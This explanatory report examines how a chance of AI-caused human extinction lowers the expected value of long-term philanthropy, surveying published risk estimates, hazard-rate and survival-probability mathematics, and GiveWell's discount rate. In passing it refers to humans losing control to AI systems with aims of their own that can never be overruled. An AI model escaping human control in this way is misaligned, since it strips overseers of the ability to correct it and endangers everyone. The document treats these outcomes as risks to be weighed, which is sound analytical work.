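# How far a chance of AI-caused extinction lowers the value of other long-term work

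## The question and the risk estimates behind it

Charities, governments and private donors spend much of their money on things that pay off decades later, and they usually assume people will be alive to benefit. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now think there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone before then. If they are right, this spending is worth less than it seems. How much less depends on how large the danger is, when it comes and whether it ever passes.

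Suppose a foundation can put $10 million into tuberculosis research. Its scientists expect the research to produce a vaccine in 30 years that will save 10,000 lives. Its director believes there is a one in five chance that AI will have killed every human before then, in which case the vaccine would save nobody. The director can account for this risk by calculating an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0.8 × 10,000 plus 0.2 × 0, or 8,000 lives. A rival project that would save 9,000 lives in the next few months now comes out ahead, though the foundation would have turned it down before accounting for the risk.

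In this calculation, extinction means the death of all humans, while existential catastrophe is a wider term. In the Bangkok Post article *Will humans survive the next 100 years?*, Peter Singer traces the wider term's popularity to a 2002 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for outcomes that destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is one such outcome. Another is that people survive under AI systems they can never again overrule, in which case a tuberculosis vaccine might still save lives.

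Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It could arrive without killing anyone, so forecasts of when it will arrive are not estimates of extinction risk.

The last term is the hazard rate, the probability per year of extinction, given that humanity has survived so far. At a hazard rate of 1%, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the year. The rate can change over time. A single dangerous transition would raise it for a few years, after which it would fall to almost zero, while a threat that recurs for as long as people exist would keep it high indefinitely.

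AI could also make the vaccine worthless without harming anybody. If an AI system finds a cure for tuberculosis in 2040, nobody will need the foundation's vaccine when it arrives. A project "washes out" in this way when its effects disappear because the world has changed, although humanity survives. Washing out may well be the bigger worry for some projects, but it needs a separate estimate because it depends on what AI does for people rather than on whether they live. From here on, this report considers only the discount for extinction.

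### When the benefits arrive

Even malaria bednets, which look like the most immediate purchase in global health, provide much of their benefit decades later. A net lasts two or three years and prevents deaths, mostly of small children, that would have happened in that time. The benefit is the rest of the child's life, and if she lives another 60 years, 40 of them are more than two decades away.

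Deworming and schooling cost money now, and much of their return comes later, as higher adult wages. An eight-year-old who gets a deworming pill this year will start full-time work in about ten years and stop in about fifty. The timing of returns from basic science is less predictable, because a finding may go unused for decades and then stay useful for centuries.

Most of the benefits of climate mitigation come after 2050, because cutting carbon dioxide emissions today barely changes this decade's temperatures. In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st-Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 experts, published estimates of these long-term benefits and of the harm from losing health aid. According to UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100*, holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C could save 1.89 billion years of healthy life, and a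 collapse of international health aid could lead to the loss of up to 1.5 billion by 2100. These totals build up over most of a century, and the healthy years expected late in that period count only if humanity survives until then.

A law against cages for hens typically gives farmers some years to comply, then helps each new flock for as long as the law stands. An endowment pays out a few per cent a year indefinitely, so most of its payments come after any given date. Preventing pandemics and nuclear war is unusual because it helps immediately by lowering this year's danger, but a donor who values it mainly as insurance against extinction expects nearly all the benefit to go to generations not yet born.

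### Estimates of AI-caused extinction

Much of the later discussion starts from estimates by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from AI alone. *AI could possibly end humanity*, by Broad and Metz, quotes his figure of 1 in 30 for pandemics. Ord calls the total very rough, and he left it unchanged in a later review. Singer, in the Bangkok Post, describes the 1 in 6 as the chance that our species dies out, but Ord's estimate also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction, so it is too high to use as the chance of extinction.

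The organisers of the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) for the probability of human extinction by 2100. They counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. The results came out in 2023. For all causes together, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives a median of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. For AI alone, Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports 3% from the AI experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters, about an eightfold difference.

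In September 2026 several AI researchers publicly gave much higher figures. The most usable came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, because it specifies an outcome and a period. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The figure is his personal judgment and has no upper bound. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Anthropic has adopted no such figure and that Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low.

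Other statements are harder to use. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he finds "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss. Neither figure, as reported, comes with a date. Both men were interviewed by the non-profit Palisade Research, which recruited people through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the chance is at least 95%, but only if AI development stays on its present course (Zerkalo.az, *ИИ уничтожит человечество с вероятностью 95%*, citing The Times). To use his figure,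 a donor would first have to decide how likely that course is to continue. Paul Christiano gives no number, but sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, which would not necessarily mean extinction (quoted in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Surveys reach people who do not volunteer their views. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers since 2016, and in September 2026 it published the results of a survey it had conducted in December 2024. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, about a tenth of the recipients replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the replies. The group thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented.

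The 10% is hard to interpret. The researchers gave their probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces from the 2023 round. Their answers don't show how much of the 10% is extinction. The question also has no end date. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about only the next 100 years, and the typical answer was again 5%, as IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported. Respondents may place nearly all the danger within a century, or they may have barely noticed the limit. Critics, including those in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, have also attacked the question's framing.

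The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer was around 50%. Those people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so their answers can't be taken to represent any other group. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer poll, in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a policy preference, so it can't be used to calculate a discount on the value of other long-term work.

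The best 2026 estimates for specific dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and later scores them. In late spring it asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr gives the median expert's answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. When the institute asked both groups to assume rapid AI progress, their estimates roughly doubled.

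Killing a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction, but the answers still set a ceiling on extinction risk, since any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as catastrophe. If the same ratio held now, the 5% chance of catastrophe would imply an extinction risk of a little over 1%, though that is a guess because the ratio comes from a different panel. The risk that the experts assign to each period, divided by its length in years, stays between about 0.06% and 0.09% a year through 2100, so the median expert's figures do not look like one dangerous decade followed by safety.

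*Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the Lancet Commission put two threats in its top category, those that could lead to human extinction by 2100: nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI. The label "malicious use" is misleading because the commission also includes loss of control to an AI with aims of its own, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission specifies the outcome and the period but gives no probability, saying only that the likelihood remains low, which could mean one in twenty or one in ten thousand.

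Sceptics rarely give a number either. Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" and that an escaped virus worries him much more than an escaped AI. This is partly a claim about timing, which directly affects the discount. If the danger is 60 years off, a vaccine due in 30 years has time to do some good first. The AI Impacts respondents' forecasts are little help with timing. Their 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their 50% date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap.

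Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne calls the extinction arguments "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Ian Bremmer, writing for GZERO Media, expects AI to cause crises rather than the end of civilisation, and he points out that companies preparing to go public benefit from making their products sound all-powerful. That suspicion is fair, and it would explain why people at the laboratories give higher figures than outside forecasters do, although it fits badly with researchers resigning over the danger. It also gives no reason to doubt the superforecasters' lower figures. The decision about the tuberculosis vaccine is the same whether the chance of extinction is 0.4% or zero, so a sceptic does not need to settle on an exact number.

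### Why a percentage alone gives no discount

Suppose a donor knows only that AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, and wants to know what a benefit 30 years away is worth. If the 10% covers the next ten years and each later decade is just as dangerous, humanity's chance of reaching year 30 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the benefit loses about 27% of its value. If the danger passes after the first ten years, the loss is 10%. If the 10% is spread evenly over a century, the loss is about 3%. If the 10% also includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, all three losses shrink by an unknown amount.

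Risk estimates easily lose their time period and outcome when they are repeated. In the summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), researchers give a chance of more than 10% "this decade", but the article quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade". "This decade" leaves about four years for the same risk instead of ten, so the risk per year is two to three times as high. GZERO Media changed his "more than 10%" to "around" 10%, which turns a minimum into a best guess.

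The table converts the main figures into an average risk per year, the constant hazard rate that would produce each total over its period.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in CBS News | AI kills all humans | 10 years | more than 10% | more than 1.05% |
| AI experts in 2022, in Digital Watch | extinction by AI | to 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
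| Superforecasters in 2022, in Digital Watch | extinction by AI | to 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Experts in 2026, in Insider.gr | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | to 2100 | 5% | 0.07%, a ceiling for extinction |
| Ord in 2020 | existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% | 0.11%, a ceiling for extinction |
| AI researchers in 2024, in Portfolio | extinction or permanent disempowerment | none | 10% | cannot be worked out |

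Among the rows about extinction itself, the highest rate is about 200 times the lowest. If Hubinger's minimum rate held for 30 years, the foundation's vaccine would lose more than a quarter of its expected value, compared with about 0.14% at the superforecasters' rate.

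## How a chance of extinction lowers the value of later benefits

Both of those losses come from one multiplication: the lives the vaccine would save in year 30, times the probability that anyone is alive in year 30. A project that pays out over many years needs the same multiplication for each of them. Let b(t) be the benefit that arrives in year t if humanity is still there to receive it, and S(t) the probability that it is. The expected value of the project is then

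S(1) × b(1) + S(2) × b(2) + S(3) × b(3) + …

for as long as the benefits last.

The survival probabilities come from the hazard rates. Humanity reaches the end of year 3 only by surviving years 1, 2 and 3, so S(3) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃), where h₁ is the hazard rate in year 1, and so on. If the rate never changes, S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ. Suppose a programme provides 100 school places a year for three years, and the hazard rate is an exaggerated 10% a year. The expected number of places is 90 + 81 + 72.9, or about 244 instead of 300.

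In this formula, b(t) must be the benefit if humanity survives. If a forecaster has already lowered the estimated benefit to account for the chance of global catastrophe, multiplying it by the probability of survival counts the same risk twice. The formula also sets the benefit to zero after human extinction, which is obviously right for school places but less obviously right for benefits to animals. Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that the standard discounting framework ignores animals' interests.

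### From one person's death to everyone's

Economists first used this calculation for the death of a single person. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) modelled someone deciding how much to spend and save without knowing how long they will live. The person weights the satisfaction from each future year by the probability of being alive to enjoy it, then discounts it again for impatience. A later paper, *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, leaves out impatience and discounts only by the probability of survival. This report uses that version, so a healthy year of life in 2060 counts as much as one today, provided somebody is there to live it.

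In 1974 Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal applied similar reasoning to a whole economy, in a paper on how fast to use up an exhaustible resource when a substitute might be discovered at an unknown date. The mathematics is much the same for a catastrophe of unknown date, where the probability that it hasn't happened yet works like an extra discount on later benefits. Their 1979 textbook discussed extinction itself.

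Philosophers had reached the same conclusion earlier. Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that the date of a person's happiness cannot affect its value, and that posterity should count for less only to the extent that our effects on it, and "even the existence of human beings to be affected", are uncertain. In 1928, Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". For someone who agrees with both, the only reason to discount future welfare as such is that there may be nobody to experience it.

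The Stern Review, which Nicholas Stern led for the British government and published in 2006, discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity will have died out. It did not discount people's welfare merely because they will live later. At this rate, a benefit 30 years away loses only 3% of its value. Over a century, the rate implies a 9.5% chance of extinction (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and over 10,000 years it leaves humanity about one chance in 22,000 of surviving.

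Stern's rate is high by most forecasters' standards. The median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, or about 0.08% a year. Anyone who accepts that median and already discounts at Stern's rate has fully allowed for extinction, including from AI. Stern's rate does not cover Hubinger's minimum of 10% within a decade, which is about 1% a year, roughly ten times as high.

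*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates the discount for individual deaths from the discount for human extinction. Its model has a yearly chance m that a given person dies and a yearly chance M that humanity does. A purely selfish person discounts for both, because either would end their life, so the discount factor for each year is (1 − m)(1 − M). For someone who cares about a family line or society as a whole, births can offset ordinary deaths but not extinction. If the population is constant, births and ordinary deaths cancel, leaving only (1 − M). With a 1% yearly chance of ordinary death and a 30% chance of extinction over 30 years, a benefit in year 30 is worth 52% of its original value to the selfish person and 70% to someone planning for society as a whole.

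The vaccine is a case of the second kind. Many people alive today will have died by year 30, but those deaths don't reduce the vaccine's value, because new children will have been born and the foundation doesn't care which children get it. Extinction would leave no children to vaccinate. Insurance against extinction fails for a similar reason. A company can sell annuities because its customers die at different times, but no company could pay out on a policy against everyone's death.

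Growiec and Prettner also consider the case where everyone knows the date of extinction. In that case, benefits before the date need no extinction discount, and later ones are worth nothing. A smooth yearly discount applies when people do not know the date. That discount depends on what they believe about the hazard, since nobody can observe the true rate of an event that can happen only once.

Some readers will already discount later benefits for other reasons, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does with an annual rate. Extinction risk adds to that rate. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, a constant extinction hazard raises the discount rate from ρ to ρ + m, where m now stands for the extinction hazard. Macroeconomic models typically use a rate of about 5% a year, which by itself leaves a benefit in year 30 with 22% of its value. A 30% chance of extinction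 before then reduces that to 16%. This is still a 30% cut in the remaining value, but the absolute loss is much smaller than it would be without ordinary discounting.

### The same 30% in three shapes

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI causes extinction within 30 years. All of that risk might fall in year 10, perhaps because a company first runs a system capable of overpowering everyone that year. If humanity survives, it is then safe from AI. Or the hazard might be constant at about 1.19% a year for 30 years, and then either disappear or stay at that level for ever.

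The table shows the share of its value that an evenly spread benefit keeps in each case. The last column shows the expected remaining years of life for a child who would otherwise live another 60 years.

| How the 30% risk falls | Benefits in years 10 to 50 | Benefits in years 30 to 200 | Child with 60 years to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in year 10 | 70% | 70% | 45 years |
| Constant for 30 years, then none | 75% | 70% | 46 years |
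| Constant for ever | 71% | 30% | 43 years |

The child's 45 expected years are the first ten, which she gets whatever happens, plus 35 from a 70% chance of the remaining 50. The 30% risk lowers her expected years by only a quarter, from 60 to 45, because the first ten come before the danger.

Which shape is right hardly matters for benefits within the next half-century. The single event in year 10 even lowers their value slightly more than the permanent hazard does, because its full risk comes before all the benefits in years 10 to 50, while the risk from the permanent hazard is still accumulating over those years. A donor who buys bednets could leave the question open and be wrong by a few percentage points.

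Over two centuries, the loss of value depends mostly on how the risk is spread over time. Under a permanent hazard of 1.19% a year, humanity's chance of survival is 70% at year 30, 30% at year 100 and 9% at year 200. A benefit that arrives throughout the two centuries keeps 30% of its value, compared with 70% if the danger is over by year 30. Someone who endows a university for ever under the permanent hazard can expect it to provide 84 years of teaching. If they face only a single 30% risk, they can expect 70% of however long the university would otherwise have lasted, whether 200 years or 20,000.

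A temporary danger of extinction lowers the value of a project's benefits by at most a fraction p, the total probability of extinction while the danger lasts. The probability of surviving to time t, S(t), falls from 1 to 1 − p and then stays there, so even very late benefits keep at least 1 − p of their value. If the danger is permanent, S(t) keeps falling towards zero, and a benefit can lose nearly all its value if it arrives late enough. The philosopher David Thorstad assumes a permanent danger, with risk measured per century, in his argument about the value of reducing existential risk.

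The limit of p applies to benefits and not to net value, because costs usually come first. For example, a sea wall that costs 80 today and prevents damage worth 100 in year 40 has a net value of 20 if there is no extinction risk. A single 30% risk of extinction in year 10 lowers the expected benefit to 70 and the expected net value to -10. The same 30% cut would leave a project worthwhile if it had large benefits for each pound spent, but not if it was barely worth doing to begin with.

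### How much larger a later benefit has to be

Suppose a donor is choosing between a project whose benefits come before the danger and one whose benefits come after it. If the chance of extinction is p, the later project keeps a fraction 1 − p of its value, so it is the better choice only if its benefit is more than 1/(1 − p) times as large. At a 10% risk, that is about 1.1 times.

The same factor appears in *On Uncertain Lifetimes* as the fair price of a loan. Someone who borrows a dollar and will repay the loan only if still alive at the next period has to promise 1/(1 − p) dollars, where p is the chance of dying first. The extra compensates the lender for loans that borrowers die before repaying. A donor who waits for benefits until after a dangerous transition is in the lender's position, because extinction would prevent those benefits.

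This rule assumes that the early project delivers all its benefits before the danger arrives, but hardly any projects do. Most of the years gained by saving a life this year would come after year 10, and extinction would prevent those too. The last column of the following table therefore compares saving children now with saving children just after a danger in year 10, assuming that each child saved would live another 60 years if extinction didn't occur.

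| Chance of extinction | Benefit needed, against one wholly before the danger | Children to save later, for each child saved now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.02 |
| 30% | 1.43 times | 1.07 |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.17 |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.5 |
| 99% | 100 times | 17.5 |

The gap between the columns is large enough to change decisions, including the one about tuberculosis. After allowing for the director's one-in-five risk, the vaccine would save an expected 8,000 lives, fewer than the 9,000 its rival would save at once. The order reverses if we count years of life instead, with 60 for each person saved and the danger in year 10. Those the rival saves can expect 50 years each (ten for certain, then a 0.8 chance of 50 more), or 450,000 years in all. The vaccine's 10,000 people each have a 0.8 chance of 60 years, or 480,000 in all. The vaccine stays ahead unless the danger comes later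 than about year 27. Years of life seem the better measure here, because a life that ends after a decade is not the benefit the rival's supporters had in mind.

The first column also shows that disagreement about the size of the risk matters more when the estimates are high. Raising the estimate from 5% to 10% increases the required benefit from 1.05 to 1.11 times, which will rarely change a donor's decision, since estimates of what a project achieves are seldom that precise. Going from 90% to 99% increases it from 10 to 100 times. At Soares's 95%, which he gives for the present course of AI development, it would be 20 times. A donor's choice therefore depends little on whether they accept the superforecasters' estimate or the median AI researcher's, but accepting Soares's would affect it a great deal.

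The rule also gives the risk at which a decision would change. The donor should prefer a later project that is twice as good at any risk below 50%, and one that is ten times as good at any risk below 90%. Finding this threshold is often easier than settling on a value for p. A donor who thinks basic research does four times as much good as immediate relief only has to decide whether the chance of extinction before the research brings its benefits is above or below 75%.

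If two projects both produce their benefits after the danger has passed, the size of the danger doesn't affect which project is worth more. An extinction risk of p multiplies the expected value of each by 1 − p, so a vaccine that would save twice as many lives as a new drug still saves twice as many in expectation, whether p is 1% or 99%. This holds only if there is no further risk between the dates when the two benefits arrive. If the risk is permanently 1.19% a year, a benefit in year 130 is worth only 30% of an equal benefit in year 30, so the donor still has to compare the dates.

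In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord asks which choices about the long-term future come out the same whatever discount rate people use. One class of examples comes from the economist Charles Jones, who compared an immediate risk of extinction with a permanent rise in people's well-being. Suppose a technology has a one-off 10% chance of killing everyone now, and would otherwise multiply the value of every later year by the same amount. The gamble breaks even if that amount is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Discounting heavily lowers the value of the whole future, but it reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion, so the discounting cancels out. Jones assumed a constant discount rate, but Ord shows that the result still holds if the rate varies over time and if the value of each year without the technology varies too, so long as the total value is finite.

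### Planning only for the worlds in which we survive

People who worry about AI are sometimes told to plan only for the worlds where humanity survives, because nothing they do now will matter in the others. This is good advice for choosing between the vaccine and the drug. Both are worthless if extinction comes first, so the donor can assume survival and pick the better one without estimating p.

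Assuming survival can lead to the wrong choice when one project produces more benefit before the danger and the other produces more after it. Suppose a relief programme produces 60 units of benefit in the next ten years and 10 later, while a research programme produces nothing in the next ten years and 100 later. A donor who assumes survival compares 70 with 100 and chooses research. At a 50% risk of extinction, the expected totals are 65 and 50, so relief is better. Relief becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds one in three. If one project had been better in both periods, assuming survival would not have changed the choice.

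The advice also doesn't help a donor decide whether to fund either project at all. The donor could instead use the money for something that brings benefits before the danger, such as doing some good this year or taking a holiday. A donor who forgets the 50% risk will value the research at 100 and may pay up to 100 for it, twice what it is worth.

The advice fails completely for work to prevent extinction. Such work is meant to make survival more likely, but someone who considers only the worlds that survive will conclude that money spent on it was wasted, because extinction happens in none of them. The sum at the start of this section takes S(t) as given, which is reasonable for a vaccine but wrong for a project that changes S(t).

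Growiec and Prettner are gloomier about prevention. They conclude that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk discount the future more, so they have less reason to invest in anything with later benefits, including reducing the risk itself. This could be part of why governments spend so little on the problem, though the paper derives the effect from a model and does not test it against people's behaviour. The paper also allows an exception for people who believe that a particular measure would lower the risk, since they can approve it and revise their estimate of the risk downwards. That exception is very large, because hardly anyone pays for prevention without believing that it will work.

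The opposite advice, to fund only projects with quick benefits in case AI safety fails, treats extinction as certain (p = 1). At a 50% risk, a project that does three times as much good as a quick one, but only after the danger has passed, is still worth one and a half times as much. Extinction would also kill the people whom quick projects save, so a donor who expects it is often paying for ten more years of life rather than sixty.

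### When the hazard itself is uncertain

So far p and h have been single numbers, but people are unsure what those numbers should be. A donor might take both Irving's 50% and the superforecasters' 0.38% seriously. If the danger comes once and then passes, the donor can simply average the two. Equal credence in each gives a chance of extinction of about 25%, which the donor can use in all the calculations above.

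A donor who is unsure of the extinction risk should average the possible risks before working out how much better a later project must be to make up for it. If the donor gives equal credence to a risk of zero and a risk of 99%, the average risk is 49.5%. A later project then has roughly an even chance of delivering its full benefit, so it should be about twice as good. Working out the required benefit for each case first, 1 times and 100 times, and then averaging those gives about 50 times, which is too high by a factor of 25.

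The mistake is easier to make with a lasting hazard. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, found it in how environmental economists treated interest rates. They used a single best guess of future rates to value benefits centuries away, such as a more stable climate, and compound interest reduced those benefits to almost nothing. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that they should average the discount factors (what a dollar at a given date is worth now) instead of the rates. Under high rates, the discount factor soon becomes so small that it adds almost nothing to the average. The average then comes almost entirely from the possibility of low rates, so the effective discount rate falls over time towards the lowest rate that anyone thinks possible.

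He was writing about the return on capital, but the same arithmetic applies to extinction because survival probabilities compound in the same way. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes the version for hazards, which it credits to Sozou. In this version, a decision-maker who is unsure of the hazard rate should weight the result for each possible rate by the probability that the rate is correct.

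Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that there is no extinction hazard and that the hazard is 5% a year forever. Using the average rate of 2.5% gives very different answers from averaging the survival probabilities.

| Years from now | Survival, averaging the two outcomes | Survival, using the average rate of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 78% |
| 30 | 61% | 47% |
| 100 | 50% | 8% |
| 300 | 50% | 0.05% |

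The first column is right. If the hazard is 5%, humanity has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century, and if it is zero, humanity is certain to last. The donor thinks the two are equally likely, so the overall chance is about 50%. The 8% figure assumes a hazard of 2.5%, which the donor rules out.

With extinction, the falling rate has a simple interpretation that it lacks for interest rates, because survival is evidence about the hazard. People still alive in year 30 should suspect that the hazard was never 5%, since they would probably be dead if it had been. The donor's 50% credence in the dangerous view would have fallen to 18% by then, and to under 1% by year 100. To compare a benefit in year 101 with one in year 100, today's donor should therefore use the hazard that survivors in year 100 would expect, which is about 0.03% a year rather than 2.5%.

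Few people's beliefs consist of just two equally likely possibilities. A donor could keep Stern's 0.1% a year as the average but spread their credence over many rates, with low ones likelier than high ones. If the spread is exponential, humanity's chance of lasting t years is 1/(1 + 0.001t). The chance of lasting a century is then 90.9%, almost the same as the 90.5% under Stern's fixed rate. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is 9%, compared with one in 22,000 under the fixed rate. This uncertainty makes no practical difference to the value of a tuberculosis vaccine. But it makes a benefit that arrives in year 10,000 worth about 2,000 times as much as under the fixed rate, and a benefit spread evenly over the whole 10,000 years about 2.4 times as much.

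Much of this depends on how low the lowest credible rate is. In the example above, the donor thought the rate might be zero, so their probability of survival never fell below 50%. If the optimistic view were 0.1% a year instead, that probability would be 46% after a century, 18% after 1,000 years and almost nothing after 10,000. The discount rate would eventually settle at 0.1%, as Weitzman's result implies, which is still high enough to greatly reduce the value of a very long future.

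The low rate also has to last. Weitzman notes that if rates eventually drift back towards an average, his conclusion holds for future centuries but fails for remote millennia. For extinction, it matters whether the hazard is unknown but fixed or keeps changing. Suppose the hazard is either zero or 5% a year, with equal probability, and never changes. Humanity then has a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 years. If each century instead brings a new draw between the same two rates, perhaps because it brings its own dangerous inventions, humanity would almost certainly need to draw zero ten times in a row to survive that long, and its chance is about 0.1%.

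## How charity evaluators and donors apply the discount

Charity evaluators rarely use a range of possible hazard rates. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities to donors, applies a single discount of 1.4% a year for catastrophes and upheavals of every kind. Much of the debate about AI and charitable giving has been over whether that rate is too low.

### GiveWell's 4%

The 1.4% is part of a 4% discount rate that GiveWell (2020) set out in an internal note. The largest part, 1.7%, is there because GiveWell expects people's spending to grow by about 3% a year as incomes rise, and extra money does less for people who already have more. Another 0.9% covers gains that build on themselves without showing up as income, such as better nutrition and less stress, which are worth more the sooner they start. GiveWell adds nothing for impatience. The remaining 1.4% is for what it calls "temporal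 uncertainty", the yearly chance that some unforeseen change stops the expected benefits from arriving, such as a major change in the structure of the economy, a catastrophe or political instability. This excludes the recipient's own death, which GiveWell accounts for elsewhere.

The 1.4% was the judgment of one researcher, James Snowden, not the result of a forecast. Caitlin McGugan, a colleague who looked at the question independently, preferred a total of 6% but thought 4% reasonable. The gap between their totals is about twice the yearly risk of AI-caused extinction in Hubinger's minimum estimate.

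GiveWell's 1.4% yearly discount has to cover wars, coups and economic upheaval caused by AI as well as extinction, and GiveWell doesn't say how much of it is for extinction. If it were all for extinction, it would be generous. It takes 13% off a benefit ten years away, a little more than Hubinger's minimum requires, and it is about 35 times the yearly risk implied by the AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

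The 4% applies to income. The 2020 note says GiveWell does not discount averted deaths, but *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (Kudymowa and Hu, 2023) reports that it discounts health benefits by the 1.4% alone. GiveWell may have changed its practice in between, or the two documents may define health benefits differently. Saving a child who would then live another 60 years counts as 60 years of life with no discount, but as about 40 with 1.4% off for each year of waiting. Even a one-off 30% chance of extinction in year 10 would only reduce the 60 years to 45.

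Deworming is the programme most sensitive to the discount rate, because nearly all its estimated benefit is higher wages in adulthood. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* (2022) recalculated the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's charities at a range of rates. The results for deworming varied widely, while those for the other charities varied less because those charities mostly prevent deaths.

GiveWell said much the same when the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked about discounting the future more steeply. A 10% rate would lower the estimated earnings benefits of all four of its top charities, but GiveWell did not expect this to change its recommendations. Deworming, which was not among the four, would look worse. In a simple calculation where a treated child earns a little more each year for 40 years, starting ten years after treatment, raising the rate from 4% to 10% removes 72% of the value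 of the extra earnings. Donors who want the real figures can enter their own rate in a copy of GiveWell's published workbook.

### The case for a higher rate

In October 2022, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that the 1.4% was incompatible with the dates many AI safety researchers gave for transformative AI (TAI). The author suspected that GiveWell was disagreeing with these researchers unintentionally.

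The calculation starts from the date by which a forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had given 2040, then 18 years away. If AI has the same chance x of arriving each year, then (1 − x)^18 = 0.5, so x is 3.8%. A survey of 738 experts by AI Impacts gave 2059, or 37 years, which makes x 1.9%. The 1.4% presumably covers pandemics and wars, so the author left some room for those and proposed total rates of 7% for Cotra's date and 5% for the survey's. In GiveWell's model, deworming charities are 45% to 46% less cost-effective at a 7% rate than at a 4% rate, and 19% less cost-effective at a 5% rate. The simple wage example gives nearly the same losses, 49% and 21%, so the result doesn't depend on the details of GiveWell's spreadsheet.

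The result depends on x, which is a forecast of AI's arrival and therefore far too high as an extinction rate. If AI's arrival had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and the danger then passed, the wages would lose about 6% of their value with Cotra's arrival date. The author also concedes that a constant x is crude, because forecasters expect the chance to rise as the date approaches. A better model would track the probability that the world has not changed by each year, which for extinction is S(t).

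The same author's other criticism, that GiveWell should spread its credence over many possible rates instead of using a single 4%, has the opposite effect. As with Weitzman's interest rates, it makes late benefits more valuable. Someone who thinks 1% and 7% equally likely has an average rate of 4%, yet should value the wages from deworming 36% more highly than someone who is sure of 4%. When the author raised this with Rethink Priorities, the research group that employs Kudymowa and Hu, it replied that the point was valid but that GiveWell and the reviewers had agreed to leave it out. A donor who accepted both criticisms might end up close to GiveWell's original position.

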